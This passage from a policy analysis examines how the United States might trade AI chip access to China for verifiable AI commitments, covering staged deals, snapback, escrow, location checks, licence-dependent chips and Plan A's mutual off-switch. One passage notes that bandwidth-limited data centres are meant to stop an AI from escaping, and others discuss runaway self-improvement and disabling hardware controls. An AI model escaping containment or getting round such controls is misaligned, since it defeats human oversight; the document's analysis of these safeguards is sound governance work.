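Beijing also distrusts the chips themselves. In the summer of 2025 Kratsios suggested that Nvidia's chips could contain location tracking to help catch smugglers. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 posed security risks, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said the chip was neither advanced nor safe. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and back doors". Chinese officials had also warned companies doing government-related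 work against using Nvidia's chips.

The inquiry is weak evidence that the H20 had a back door. Gordon reports no such finding, and Beijing had a commercial reason to raise doubts about a competitor to Huawei. Beijing's concern about future chips is harder to dismiss. The location checks in the Chip Security Act and the remote shut-off in some proposals for a safer trade would reassure Washington and alarm Beijing because they would make it possible to locate or disable chips after they are sold.

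Chinese commentators also object to a slowdown in which the American controls stay in place. After Amodei called for one in September, the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published the views of three researchers. According to Stan, one of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Another, Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". On that view, Beijing has little reason to treat Anthropic's proposal as neutral advice about safety.

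Xiang's objection has some force. Even if both countries kept every training run below the same limit, the United States would still have many more chips for running its models and could train larger ones sooner if the agreement collapsed. If the controls also kept tightening, China's position would get worse for as long as it complied. Beijing would probably want at least a promise of no new restrictions, and perhaps some relaxation, before accepting such a limit.

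But the United States could also meet this objection while keeping the controls, by accepting limits on its own largest data centres or by pausing first and giving up some of its lead. Amodei's looser slowdown is harder to defend to a Chinese audience, because it would use the controls to make up for the lack of a binding agreement. The truly global and verifiable pause that he supported in December would require less one-sided sacrifices from China, though the controls would still give the United States an advantage.

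Party newspapers are a better guide to Beijing's public line than to what it would accept in private. Its diplomats have sounded more interested in cooperation. China called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing the technology (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026), and Xi promoted AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level talks agreed in September as an attempt to make the relationship more durable.

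Others in China expect little from summits. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest Trump–Xi meeting of 2026 but thought it would not change the American decision to compete with China. He warned against "excessive illusions" about them. The new chip restrictions three days earlier support his view.

Beijing may want predictability more than it wants H200s. It left hundreds of thousands of the chips in Hong Kong, yet Garcia Herrero thought stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" was very important to Beijing. A promise to freeze the controls would also have one advantage for Washington, which would transfer no hardware and could withdraw the promise after a breach. But Beijing would doubt the promise because Washington could withdraw it so easily.

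### What the episodes imply for an AI deal

Since 2025, Washington has sold chip access for revenue and trade terms. No public account describes it asking China to limit its AI development, so the lack of a limit doesn't mean China refused one. Neither the relaxations nor the truce shows whether China would agree to such a limit in exchange for chips, or keep to it.

They do suggest that the United States should not trade chips for talks. It obtained the dialogue and the incident channel without relaxing its chip controls in return. The H200 licences are unlikely to have helped much by improving the general mood, because Beijing was blocking most of those chips. A verified cap on training would be a far greater sacrifice for China than attending meetings, and might well require a US concession.

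Washington's handling of chip access has also weakened China's incentive to offer concessions. Beijing gained permission to buy H200s without making any AI commitment, so it may expect to gain more without making one. It then lost access to rented compute just before a summit on AI cooperation, which suggests that cooperating would not protect it from new controls.

Washington could strengthen that incentive by relaxing a specific control only in return for a specific commitment. The H200 would be a weak offer, given how few Beijing has let in. Newer chips, high-bandwidth memory or a freeze on new controls might be worth more to Beijing, though the chips and memory would also add more to Chinese compute.

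The first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, so negotiators already have a place to discuss such a deal. That makes it easier to link chips to AI commitments, but it also means that disputes about soybeans and rare earths could disrupt any AI agreement. If the truce lapses on 10 January, the AI talks could end too.

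## Trading in stages

Even when the United States relaxes a specific control in return for a specific commitment, China could break that commitment after receiving the chips if they are all delivered at once. Supporters of a staged trade would divide it into small steps, with each government taking its next step only after checking the other's last one. The United States still could not recover chips it had delivered, but it would risk only a few at a time. Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) describes a sweeping agreement to slow AI as unlikely and narrower cooperation as possible, which also favours starting small.

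### Who goes first, and how much at a time

As a rule, the country whose step is easier to undo should go first. Washington can safely open by promising no new controls, because it could withdraw that promise within a day. It should deliver chips only after China has taken the step promised in return. China also takes risks by going first, because it cannot recover months lost to a pause or take back what inspectors learn about where its data centres are. Washington should therefore deliver chips in batches during a long pause, instead of promising one large delivery at the end.

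Each tranche must be large enough that China would rather wait for the next one than cheat, but small enough that the United States can accept losing the chips that arrive before it discovers a breach and stops deliveries.

Suppose Washington delivers chips every quarter and could tolerate China obtaining 200,000 of them while cheating. If two deliveries would arrive before the cut-off, each can contain at most 100,000 chips. Suppose also that China loses as much each quarter by keeping its promise as it would gain from 60,000 chips, and that its discount factor is 0.97 per quarter. The compliance condition then requires each delivery to contain at least 60,000/0.97², or about 64,000 chips, so any size between 64,000 and 100,000 would work. If four deliveries would arrive before the cut-off, the maximum falls to 50,000 and the minimum rises to about 68,000, so no size works. Faster detection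 would help by reducing the number of deliveries that arrive before the cut-off, but dividing the chips into smaller deliveries would not help.

Negotiators should measure a tranche against China's supply of chips, because a quantity that is tiny relative to American production may matter a great deal in China. If one B300 is equivalent to 2.5 H200s, 100,000 H200s equal 40,000 B300s. That is less than 1 percent of estimated American production in 2026, but 25 to 65 percent of Huawei's.

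In Gan's baseline, a tranche that gave the follower 20 percent more compute would speed up its own research by only about 10 percent. Its total progress would initially speed up by only about 2 percent, because most of that progress comes from the leader's ideas. But ten such tranches would multiply the follower's compute by six and its own research speed by two and a half, so the schedule needs to limit the total as well as each delivery.

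### What releases a tranche and what stops the next one

Both governments need to agree in advance on the evidence required for the release of each tranche. To check a chip declaration, inspectors could compare the declared total with sales records, power use and satellite images, then visit a sample of sites. A training limit is harder to check because inspectors must also establish what the chips are doing.

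Experts disagree about how ready verification methods are. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that verification is feasible because about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. But Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls the science of verification "nascent" in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Both could be right, since it is easier to find a large data centre than to prove that nobody is using it for a forbidden training run.

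Early steps should therefore include work on verification. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the period in which a pause can be supported from 18.9 months to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start.

A snapback rule needs clear triggers and a default for what happens if officials do nothing. Triggers could include a refused inspection, an undeclared data centre or a training run above the limit. A late report might delay one tranche, while a secret training run would end them all. The default matters because officials often hesitate to declare a breach. If relaxations continue until someone cancels them, China can keep buying chips while officials hesitate. Having each quota expire after three months unless officials certify compliance would stop sales without anyone having to declare a breach.

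### North Korea and the missing reactor parts

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant under international inspection. In return it would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons.

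The agreement divided the reactor project into steps. An American-led consortium would first complete a significant part of the construction. North Korea then had to satisfy inspectors that it had accounted for all its nuclear material before the consortium delivered any key nuclear components. North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

This order protected the most valuable part of what was offered. The consortium abandoned the unfinished reactors in 2006 without ever delivering the key components. The freeze also stopped plutonium production at North Korea's main nuclear site for eight years.

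The deal failed partly because it left North Korea's bomb-making capacity in place for so long. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about a secret uranium-enrichment programme, a second route to a bomb outside the frozen plants. The consortium stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor. It had also kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough plutonium for several bombs, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Delays had made the reward less attractive too. Workers poured the first concrete for the promised reactors only in August 2002, a year before the first was due to be running.

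Chips are harder to withhold in this way. A reactor without its key components generates no electricity, but half an order of chips still makes a working cluster half the size. The closest parallel to the reactor is a chipmaking tool that needs foreign parts and servicing, though it may run for some time without them.

### Iran and the snapback that worked too late

The United States and its partners made concessions to Iran in stages even before the main nuclear deal. Under a preliminary agreement from November 2013, they released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in eight payments over six months. Two of the payments depended on Iran's progress in diluting its more highly enriched uranium.

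Iran concluded the main nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States on 14 July 2015. Iran acted first, cutting its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipping most of its enriched uranium abroad and filling the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. International inspectors confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the main nuclear sanctions were lifted or suspended that day. The deal scheduled further relief for 2023 and 2025.

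The UN Security Council also adopted a snapback rule. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions on Iran, but vetoing this resolution would let the sanctions return.

The sequence ensured that Iran acted before it received most of the relief, but it gave Iran much less protection against an American withdrawal. President Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the main limits. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

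Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. UN sanctions returned a month later, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. By the time of those attacks, Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The snapback could not remove that uranium or the experience Iran's engineers had gained. China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, joined Russia in refusing to recognise the restored sanctions.

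The Iran deal was in one respect easier to design than a chip trade. Iran received mostly permission to trade, which other countries could withdraw, and gave up equipment that would take time to replace. In a chip trade, the United States would give China the hardware, and China could resume training at once. Beijing can also conclude from the US withdrawal in 2018 that verified compliance does not guarantee that Washington will keep its side of the deal.

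### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below applies these lessons to chips. It is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it.

| China's step | Evidence that releases the relaxation | American relaxation | What the United States could recover after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Holds regular talks and agrees on what counts as an AI incident | A published definition and a staffed incident channel | No new chip controls for six months | Its freedom to add controls, at once |
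| 2. Reports incidents and lets joint teams test its models | Reports and test results | Rented access abroad to a few thousand H200-class chips | The access, but not models already trained |
| 3. Stops the release of models that fail agreed tests | Test results compared with public releases | Longer and larger rentals | The access, but not models already trained |
| 4. Declares its AI chips and admits inspectors | A declaration that matches sales records and site visits | Small quarterly quotas of H200-class chips, without the 25% tariff | Undelivered chips only |
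| 5. Allows a six-month trial of monitoring in some large data centres | Inspectors detect test violations staged for the trial | A small amount of rented access to newer chips | The access, but not models already trained |
| 6. Keeps training below a verified limit, which also binds the United States | Continuous monitoring in both countries | More rented access to newer chips, renewed every quarter | Future access, but not models already trained or chips delivered at step 4 |

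The more China gives up, the more valuable the American relaxation has to be. The schedule therefore relies on rented compute for the largest concessions, since Washington can end access without recovering any hardware. High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools stay under export controls throughout because they would help China build its own supply. In the last step, access continues quarter by quarter with no final delivery, so China always has future access to lose.

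Step 4 would be a weak incentive if Beijing continued to hold up H200 imports, but Washington could then offer more rented compute instead. Step 3's weakness is that one breach could do permanent damage. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Snapback would punish the release, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

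The largest problem may be delay. Six steps of six months each would take three years, during which compute would grow 64-fold at the rate Gan assumes. A training limit that was strict when negotiations began might be far too loose by the time it took effect. The two governments could save time by starting the monitoring trial alongside the first talks, but they would then have to trust each other with access to data centres much sooner.

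### The six stages of the draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a longer sequence. Its draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, includes six stages, which it presents as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

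1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and make limited declarations.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify how chips are being used.
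4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it with those safeguards.

In the fourth stage, the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility.

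None of the six stages relaxes chip controls. Each country accepts restraint in return for the other's, and the coalition would keep export controls to stop others from building superintelligence. The plan therefore shows how transparency could come before limits, but not how much chip access to offer for a given commitment.

It does address what happens to hardware when a country leaves. A withdrawing country would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. For the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an American–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence, Kokotajlo similarly proposes destroying new data centres if the deal collapses, because a resumed race could otherwise start with ten or even a hundred times as much compute.

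In theory, these clauses would recover what snapback cannot. But a country that leaves to race has the least reason to obey them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their draft relies on sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. Each country might also hesitate to destroy its data centres before seeing the other do so. If both countries accepted a remote shut-off beforehand, it would depend less on their cooperation at that moment.

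Under the draft, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would then decide whether a violation had occurred. If both members had to agree, the accused could block the finding. A chip deal could avoid this by copying the default in the Iran nuclear deal, so that restrictions returned unless both governments agreed to keep them relaxed.

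### Regulating at home first

In Plan A, Washington and Beijing reach a deal before either imposes serious rules at home. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The first American step would then be restraint rather than a delivery of hardware to China. If China refused, the United States could resume development, though it could not recover the lost time.

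Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest four ways to do this:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- a requirement to devote most compute to outside customers and a set share to published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only some time after it finishes training, perhaps nine months
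- a maximum level of risk, assessed by independent experts

They expect American restraint to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is consistent with Gan's baseline, in which the follower relies mainly on the leader's ideas.

But Gan also finds that if the follower keeps racing, a delay on using new models for research and a monthly cap on risk both raise the global chance of a catastrophe, even though they reduce the leader's own chance of causing one. They slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets the follower catch up at a dangerous stage. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly. The result depends on Gan's assumed numbers, but it is a reason to start with the minimum shares and add the other rules only if China joins.

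Neither government seemed ready for this approach in September. Beijing dismissed calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", although Singer thought it might change its position if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Anton Leicht, also of Carnegie, noted that Trump was not interested in slowing development and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

### Threatening to restrict trade

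Goldstein and Salib propose using a threat instead of a reward to push China towards a mutual slowdown. They call this "trade throttling for pacing".

Once the United States relaxes export controls and delivers chips, it can no longer withhold them to deter a later breach. If it instead threatens to restrict trade and the threat succeeds, Washington delivers no chips and can make the same threat again next year. If the threat fails, Washington can impose the restrictions and later lift them in return for compliance. A threat also avoids adding to the compute that China could use in a breakout.

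As with a relaxation, China's incentive to accept depends on how much compliance changes the outcome. Let T be the harm that the restrictions would do to China, r the chance that Washington imposes them if China refuses, and s the chance that it imposes them even if China complies. China's incentive to accept is then (r − s)T. Suppose T is 30 and complying would itself do China 6 units of harm. For China to accept, r must exceed s by at least 20 percentage points. If Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Washington would carry out the threat after a refusal, and a 25 percent chance that it would find another reason to restrict trade after China complied, the incentive is only 4.5 and China refuses. Washington could fix this by making the threat more believable or by giving a better assurance that compliance would bring relief.

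Recent experience has hurt the first of these. In October 2025 Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff unless China withdrew its new rare-earth controls by 1 November. China kept the controls, markets fell and the administration began to back down. Freymann (2025), in *It's Time for Avalanche Decoupling*, warned that this pattern was destroying American credibility, and that the United States depended too heavily on some Chinese products to cut trade all at once. Threats of smaller restrictions that increase in stages would be easier to believe because carrying them out would do the United States less harm.

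A threat also requires some trade to restrict. Washington has already cut off much of China's access to chips, so it might first have to let China rent some compute again. China would keep that access only while it kept its promise, so the arrangement would combine a reward with a threat.

### Haggling over every step

With six steps, each government has six chances to reopen the terms. China could offer a minor commitment, demand a large relaxation and then stall until it got one. At the first American–Chinese AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, while the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cited those talks in May when it argued that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal.

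The early steps do not need such a bargain. In an interview on the sidelines of the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* Both governments benefit from that even if Washington relaxes no controls. In the illustrative schedule, Washington offers only a temporary freeze on new controls in return for talks, and it could reasonably refuse to offer even that.

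The governments could agree on the whole schedule for the later steps before starting. This would limit haggling, but a fixed quota of H200s will become less valuable as Huawei's chips improve. The governments could instead define each tranche by a formula, such as a set fraction of the performance of Nvidia's newest chip. China would then know what it would receive, and the reward would not shrink just because negotiations took a long time.

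### Whether Washington would restore the controls

A snapback rule deters China only if Beijing expects the United States to use it. Companies that benefit from chip sales would have reason to oppose its use. Phenomenal World (2025) credits Jensen Huang's personal lobbying with persuading Trump to drop the H20 ban. Huang also negotiated the government's share of revenue down to 15 percent from the 20 percent Trump first wanted (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Tariff revenue would give the Treasury an interest in continued sales too, which is partly why the illustrative schedule drops the H200 tariff.

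Washington has also avoided new restrictions to protect a truce. By the end of 2025 it was declining to impose export controls or sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). The November 2026 rule on rented compute shows that it will sometimes act despite a truce. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Spillover* raised doubts about the rule's enforcement, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, forecasts that American policy will settle somewhere between dealmaking and strict enforcement. That middle course could make both the rewards and the penalties hard for Beijing to predict.

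Allied governments could make it even harder to restore controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that the existing controls rely on Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If ASML or a South Korean memory maker had rebuilt its sales to China under a deal, its government would have to accept losing them again because Washington alleged a breach. Keeping chipmaking tools and memory off the schedule avoids much of this problem.

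Congress could strengthen the snapback by writing the automatic expiry of quotas into law, so that a president who wanted to ignore a breach would have to certify Chinese compliance. A 2015 law set a partial precedent by requiring the president to certify Iran's compliance with the nuclear deal every 90 days. In October 2017 Trump refused to do so, even though inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. China would therefore want some protection against a president who refused to certify for reasons other than a breach.

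## Escrow and access that can be switched off

Snapback can stop the next delivery of chips, but China would keep the ones it already had. Several other designs would let the United States withdraw something after China had started using it.

| Design | What the United States could withdraw | What China would keep | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute outside China | All further use | Trained models and experience | In commercial use, but American rules now block most of it |
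| Chinese-owned chips in a third country | Further use, if the host cooperates | Trained models and a legal claim to the chips | Possible with existing technology |
| Escrow | Anything the third party still holds | Anything it has released | Established for money, untried for AI chips |
| Location checks | Nothing directly | Working chips | Early software exists |
| Chips that need a renewed licence | Further use, once the current licence runs out | Disabled chips and trained models | No working prototype |
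| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Uses that break agreed rules | All permitted uses | No working prototype |

### Rented compute

A Chinese developer that rents compute uploads its data and code to a data centre abroad, trains a model on the provider's chips and downloads the result. The provider can cut off access within minutes by closing the account, and the US government can order an American provider to do so. It has less direct power over a Malaysian provider, but it can refuse to license more chips for that company's data centres.

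Suppose China begins a forbidden project on 10,000 chips with four years of useful life left, and the United States finds out after three months. If the chips are in China, the project can use up to 40,000 chip-years of computing. If China is renting them and the United States cuts off access as soon as it finds out, the project gets only 2,500. But three months could be enough for a serious breach. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H200s could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, nearly eight times what DeepSeek used for R1.

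China would also keep any model it had downloaded. The supplier could prevent this by limiting how much data leaves the data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, describes data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model would take decades. The limit is meant to stop an AI from escaping, but it would also stop a customer from copying out a model. At one gigabyte a day, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take almost three years to copy. The same connection could carry about 250,000 text answers of four kilobytes each per day, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot.

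A customer could evade the limits on renting by using shell companies or splitting its work among several providers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways to monitor or control chips on a four-point scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". It rates identity checks "near-term" and billing and usage records "currently deployable", though each provider has records only of its own customers. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested this software against customers who disguise their work.

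### Chinese-owned chips in a third country

A Chinese company could instead buy chips and keep them in, say, the United Arab Emirates. The host government would agree to cut the power or seal the building after a breach. China would have more secure access than if it rented chips, since no other customer could outbid it, and the United States would not have to recover the chips from Chinese territory.

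The weakness is that the host has to act, and it would lose jobs and revenue and anger Beijing if it shut down a large data centre. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in June 2026 that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime. Closing a working one for a year would probably cost at least as much, so its owner would press the host not to close it. The owner could also remove chips a few at a time before anyone noticed a breach.

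This arrangement needs American licences but no new technology.

### Money and chips held by a third party

Escrow works best when the third party can easily tell whether each side has done what it promised. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an Algerian escrow account at the Bank of England. Algeria authorised the money's release after confirming that 52 American hostages had left Iran.

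In September 2023 the United States let about $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue move from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar, as part of a deal in which the United States and Iran each freed five prisoners. Iran could spend the money only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, before Iran had spent any of it. Within days, American officials told members of Congress that the United States and Qatar had agreed not to let Iran use the money for the time being.

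The restricted accounts protected the United States, which could still withhold the payment after getting its prisoners back. But Iran had released them as agreed, and Washington held back the money because of Iran's support for Hamas, which the exchange did not cover. A Chinese official could conclude that an escrow agent that depends on the United States is not neutral.

Researchers have published very little on escrow for AI chips, and no detailed design for an American–Chinese chip escrow seems to exist. In a simple version, the United States might send 50,000 chips to a warehouse in a neutral country. The warehouse would release them to China once inspectors confirmed that China had completed a six-month pause in AI training. If China broke the pause, the chips would go back to the United States.

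Escrow would help with the question of who goes first, because China would know that the chips existed and that Congress could not stop them from leaving the United States. But once the chips left the warehouse, China could keep them and resume training. Escrow can therefore reward a pause that has already happened, or a declaration of where China's chips are, but it cannot enforce a permanent limit on training.

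Chips also lose value while they sit in a warehouse. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls 30 percent a year, so China's reward would lose almost a third of its value if it were held for a year. The escrow agent could avoid some of this waste by running the chips in a data centre and renting them to Chinese customers until the release date.

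### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check works because signals cannot travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives five milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip must be within 500 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow down the area.

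Network delays make a chip look farther away than it is, never nearer. A smuggler who moved a chip would therefore have to extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the approved site, or disconnect the chip and hope that nobody investigated why it had stopped responding.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would make location checks a condition of export and require exporters to report diversion or tampering. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Neither the bill nor the software would let Washington switch off a chip in China. Location checks would mostly support other designs, for example by showing that Chinese-owned chips had not left the Emirates.

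They could also make a deal easier to reach. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo points out that smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are. In that case, even if Beijing wanted a deal, it could not prove that the missing chips were not in a secret project. He thinks it matters more that China can find its own chips than that the United States can.

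### Chips that stop without a renewed licence

A chip could be designed to work only while it has a valid licence:

1. The chip creates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer.
2. The issuer signs a message that contains this number and an allowance of computing operations.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits.
4. It uses up the allowance as it works, and stops when none is left.

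The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. The issuer would cut off China by no longer signing licences. A month's allowance would limit how long the chips could run after that, but a dispute or technical fault lasting more than a month would also stop legitimate work.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a version by the researcher James Petrie that repeats the licence check in as many as 10,000 small blocks across the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would take up at most half a percent of an H100. An attacker would have to deal with many blocks, but no single protective case surrounds them. A cheaper option is to adapt the counters that already measure operations on H100s. These are easier to tamper with because engineers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's control software can access them.

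China would have the chips, skilled engineers and plenty of time. It might open the chips, steal the issuer's signing key or find a design flaw it could exploit on every chip. Ansari, who wrote the assessment, thinks chips should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards are, because making them tamper-proof is unrealistic. But inspectors would then have to visit Chinese data centres to look for signs of it.

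Ansari rates secure metering on the chip as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four. Even if work started now, most chips in use would not have a secure licence system until about 2032 to 2034. H200s delivered before then would keep working without one.

### Enforcing a rule instead of cutting off the chip

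A general off-switch stops permitted work along with forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a more selective approach, in which a separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and monitor the data going in and out. It could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block work that broke an agreed rule. Under a training cap, for example, it might stop a run that reached the limit but let the same chips keep answering customers' questions.

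Both countries would have to trust the guarantee processor. They could review an existing open design or develop a new one together. Each could also supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two gave different results. Neither country could then secretly loosen the rules through its own. The duplicate parts might raise the cost of security from 5 percent to 10 percent of the device's cost.

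Requiring two processors to agree would not fully protect China from a hidden off-switch. If the American processor could give wrong results on command, the two would disagree and the device would lock. Aarne and Petrie also warn against letting one bloc design the only guarantee processor for the other's chips, because that bloc could hide a flaw in the licence system and use it to restrict the chips. Beijing suspects back doors in the H20, so it would probably insist on a joint design.

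Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. If they tested one in every thousand finished devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and a more than 99 percent chance if 5,000 were compromised. This would make it hard to compromise enough chips for a large secret training run, provided the tests can recognise a compromised device. Stealing a powerful model would be easier, since one compromised device might be enough.

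The approach also does not cover older chips or chips that China makes without guarantee processors, so a deal limited to American chips would become less effective as Huawei's output grew.

### Plan A's mutual off-switch

The most ambitious reversible design gives each country power over the other's compute. The AI Futures Project proposed it in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 that it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China ban runaway AI self-improvement around 2030, allow slower progress under mutual inspection, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Inspectors locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and each country moves its chips into data centres the other can audit.

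Plan A lets both countries keep building data centres during the slowdown, so it needs a way to destroy the new ones if the deal collapses. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and recommends using both.

One option is a chip that needs regular codes from the rival government to keep running. American chips would stop without codes from China, and Chinese chips without codes from the United States. Astral Codex Ten notes that this technology might not be ready in time, in which case the countries would need cruder kill switches or some other easy way to stop the chips.

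The other way is to build each country's new data centres where its rival could reach them. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips first to keep the rival from getting them. Either way the owner would lose the compute, with less risk of a world war than if China fired missiles at data centres in Virginia.

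Destroying the compute is supposed to be expensive. Kokotajlo wants either government to do it only to stop something worse, such as a rival's sprint to superintelligence. The governments would settle smaller disputes, such as those over tariffs, through ordinary diplomacy. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI models to keep learning after release, American regulators consider it dangerous, and the two presidents bargain until both countries ban it.

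Part of Plan A is irreversible. It requires companies to publish their AI research, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession to China. In return, the deal locks in some of the American compute advantage. Kokotajlo prefers to slow algorithmic progress and let compute grow, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. For the same reason, the United States could not take back the published research. If China gets most of its progress from American ideas, as in Gan's baseline, publishing the research could matter more than the chips.

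### Whether either country would use it

In his Forethought critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the extra compute to flammable material stored beside a fire. In Plan A, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal could therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

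A few days' delay in detecting or stopping a breach could then be too long. The cheating country might copy its models elsewhere, secretly disable the off-switches and send troops to guard its data centres. Davidson suggests banning each country's armed forces from the area around its own facilities. More participants would complicate matters. If Europe put some data centres within China's reach and some within America's, neither country could destroy all of them alone.

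Davidson worries most that the victim of a breach would choose not to respond. Fear of retaliation stops a country from launching a nuclear first strike, but in Plan A it might stop a country from punishing a breach. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would expect to lose its own. Because both countries keep older chips in storage, China's compute would also drop from about half the American level to a tenth. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could be most of the physical economy.

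In the interview, Kokotajlo accepts that a country might hesitate, but says it would do so only if it thought the danger was fairly low. He adds that the world would still have gained several years of slower development. This is only a partial answer, because a government might also hesitate when the danger was high if it could not bear the economic cost.

Davidson suggests that automated systems might eventually carry out the destruction without human approval. That would prevent hesitation but make a false alarm much more dangerous. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres already give each country a reason to strike or seize first in a crisis. A country with submarines can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, but these data centres could not survive one.

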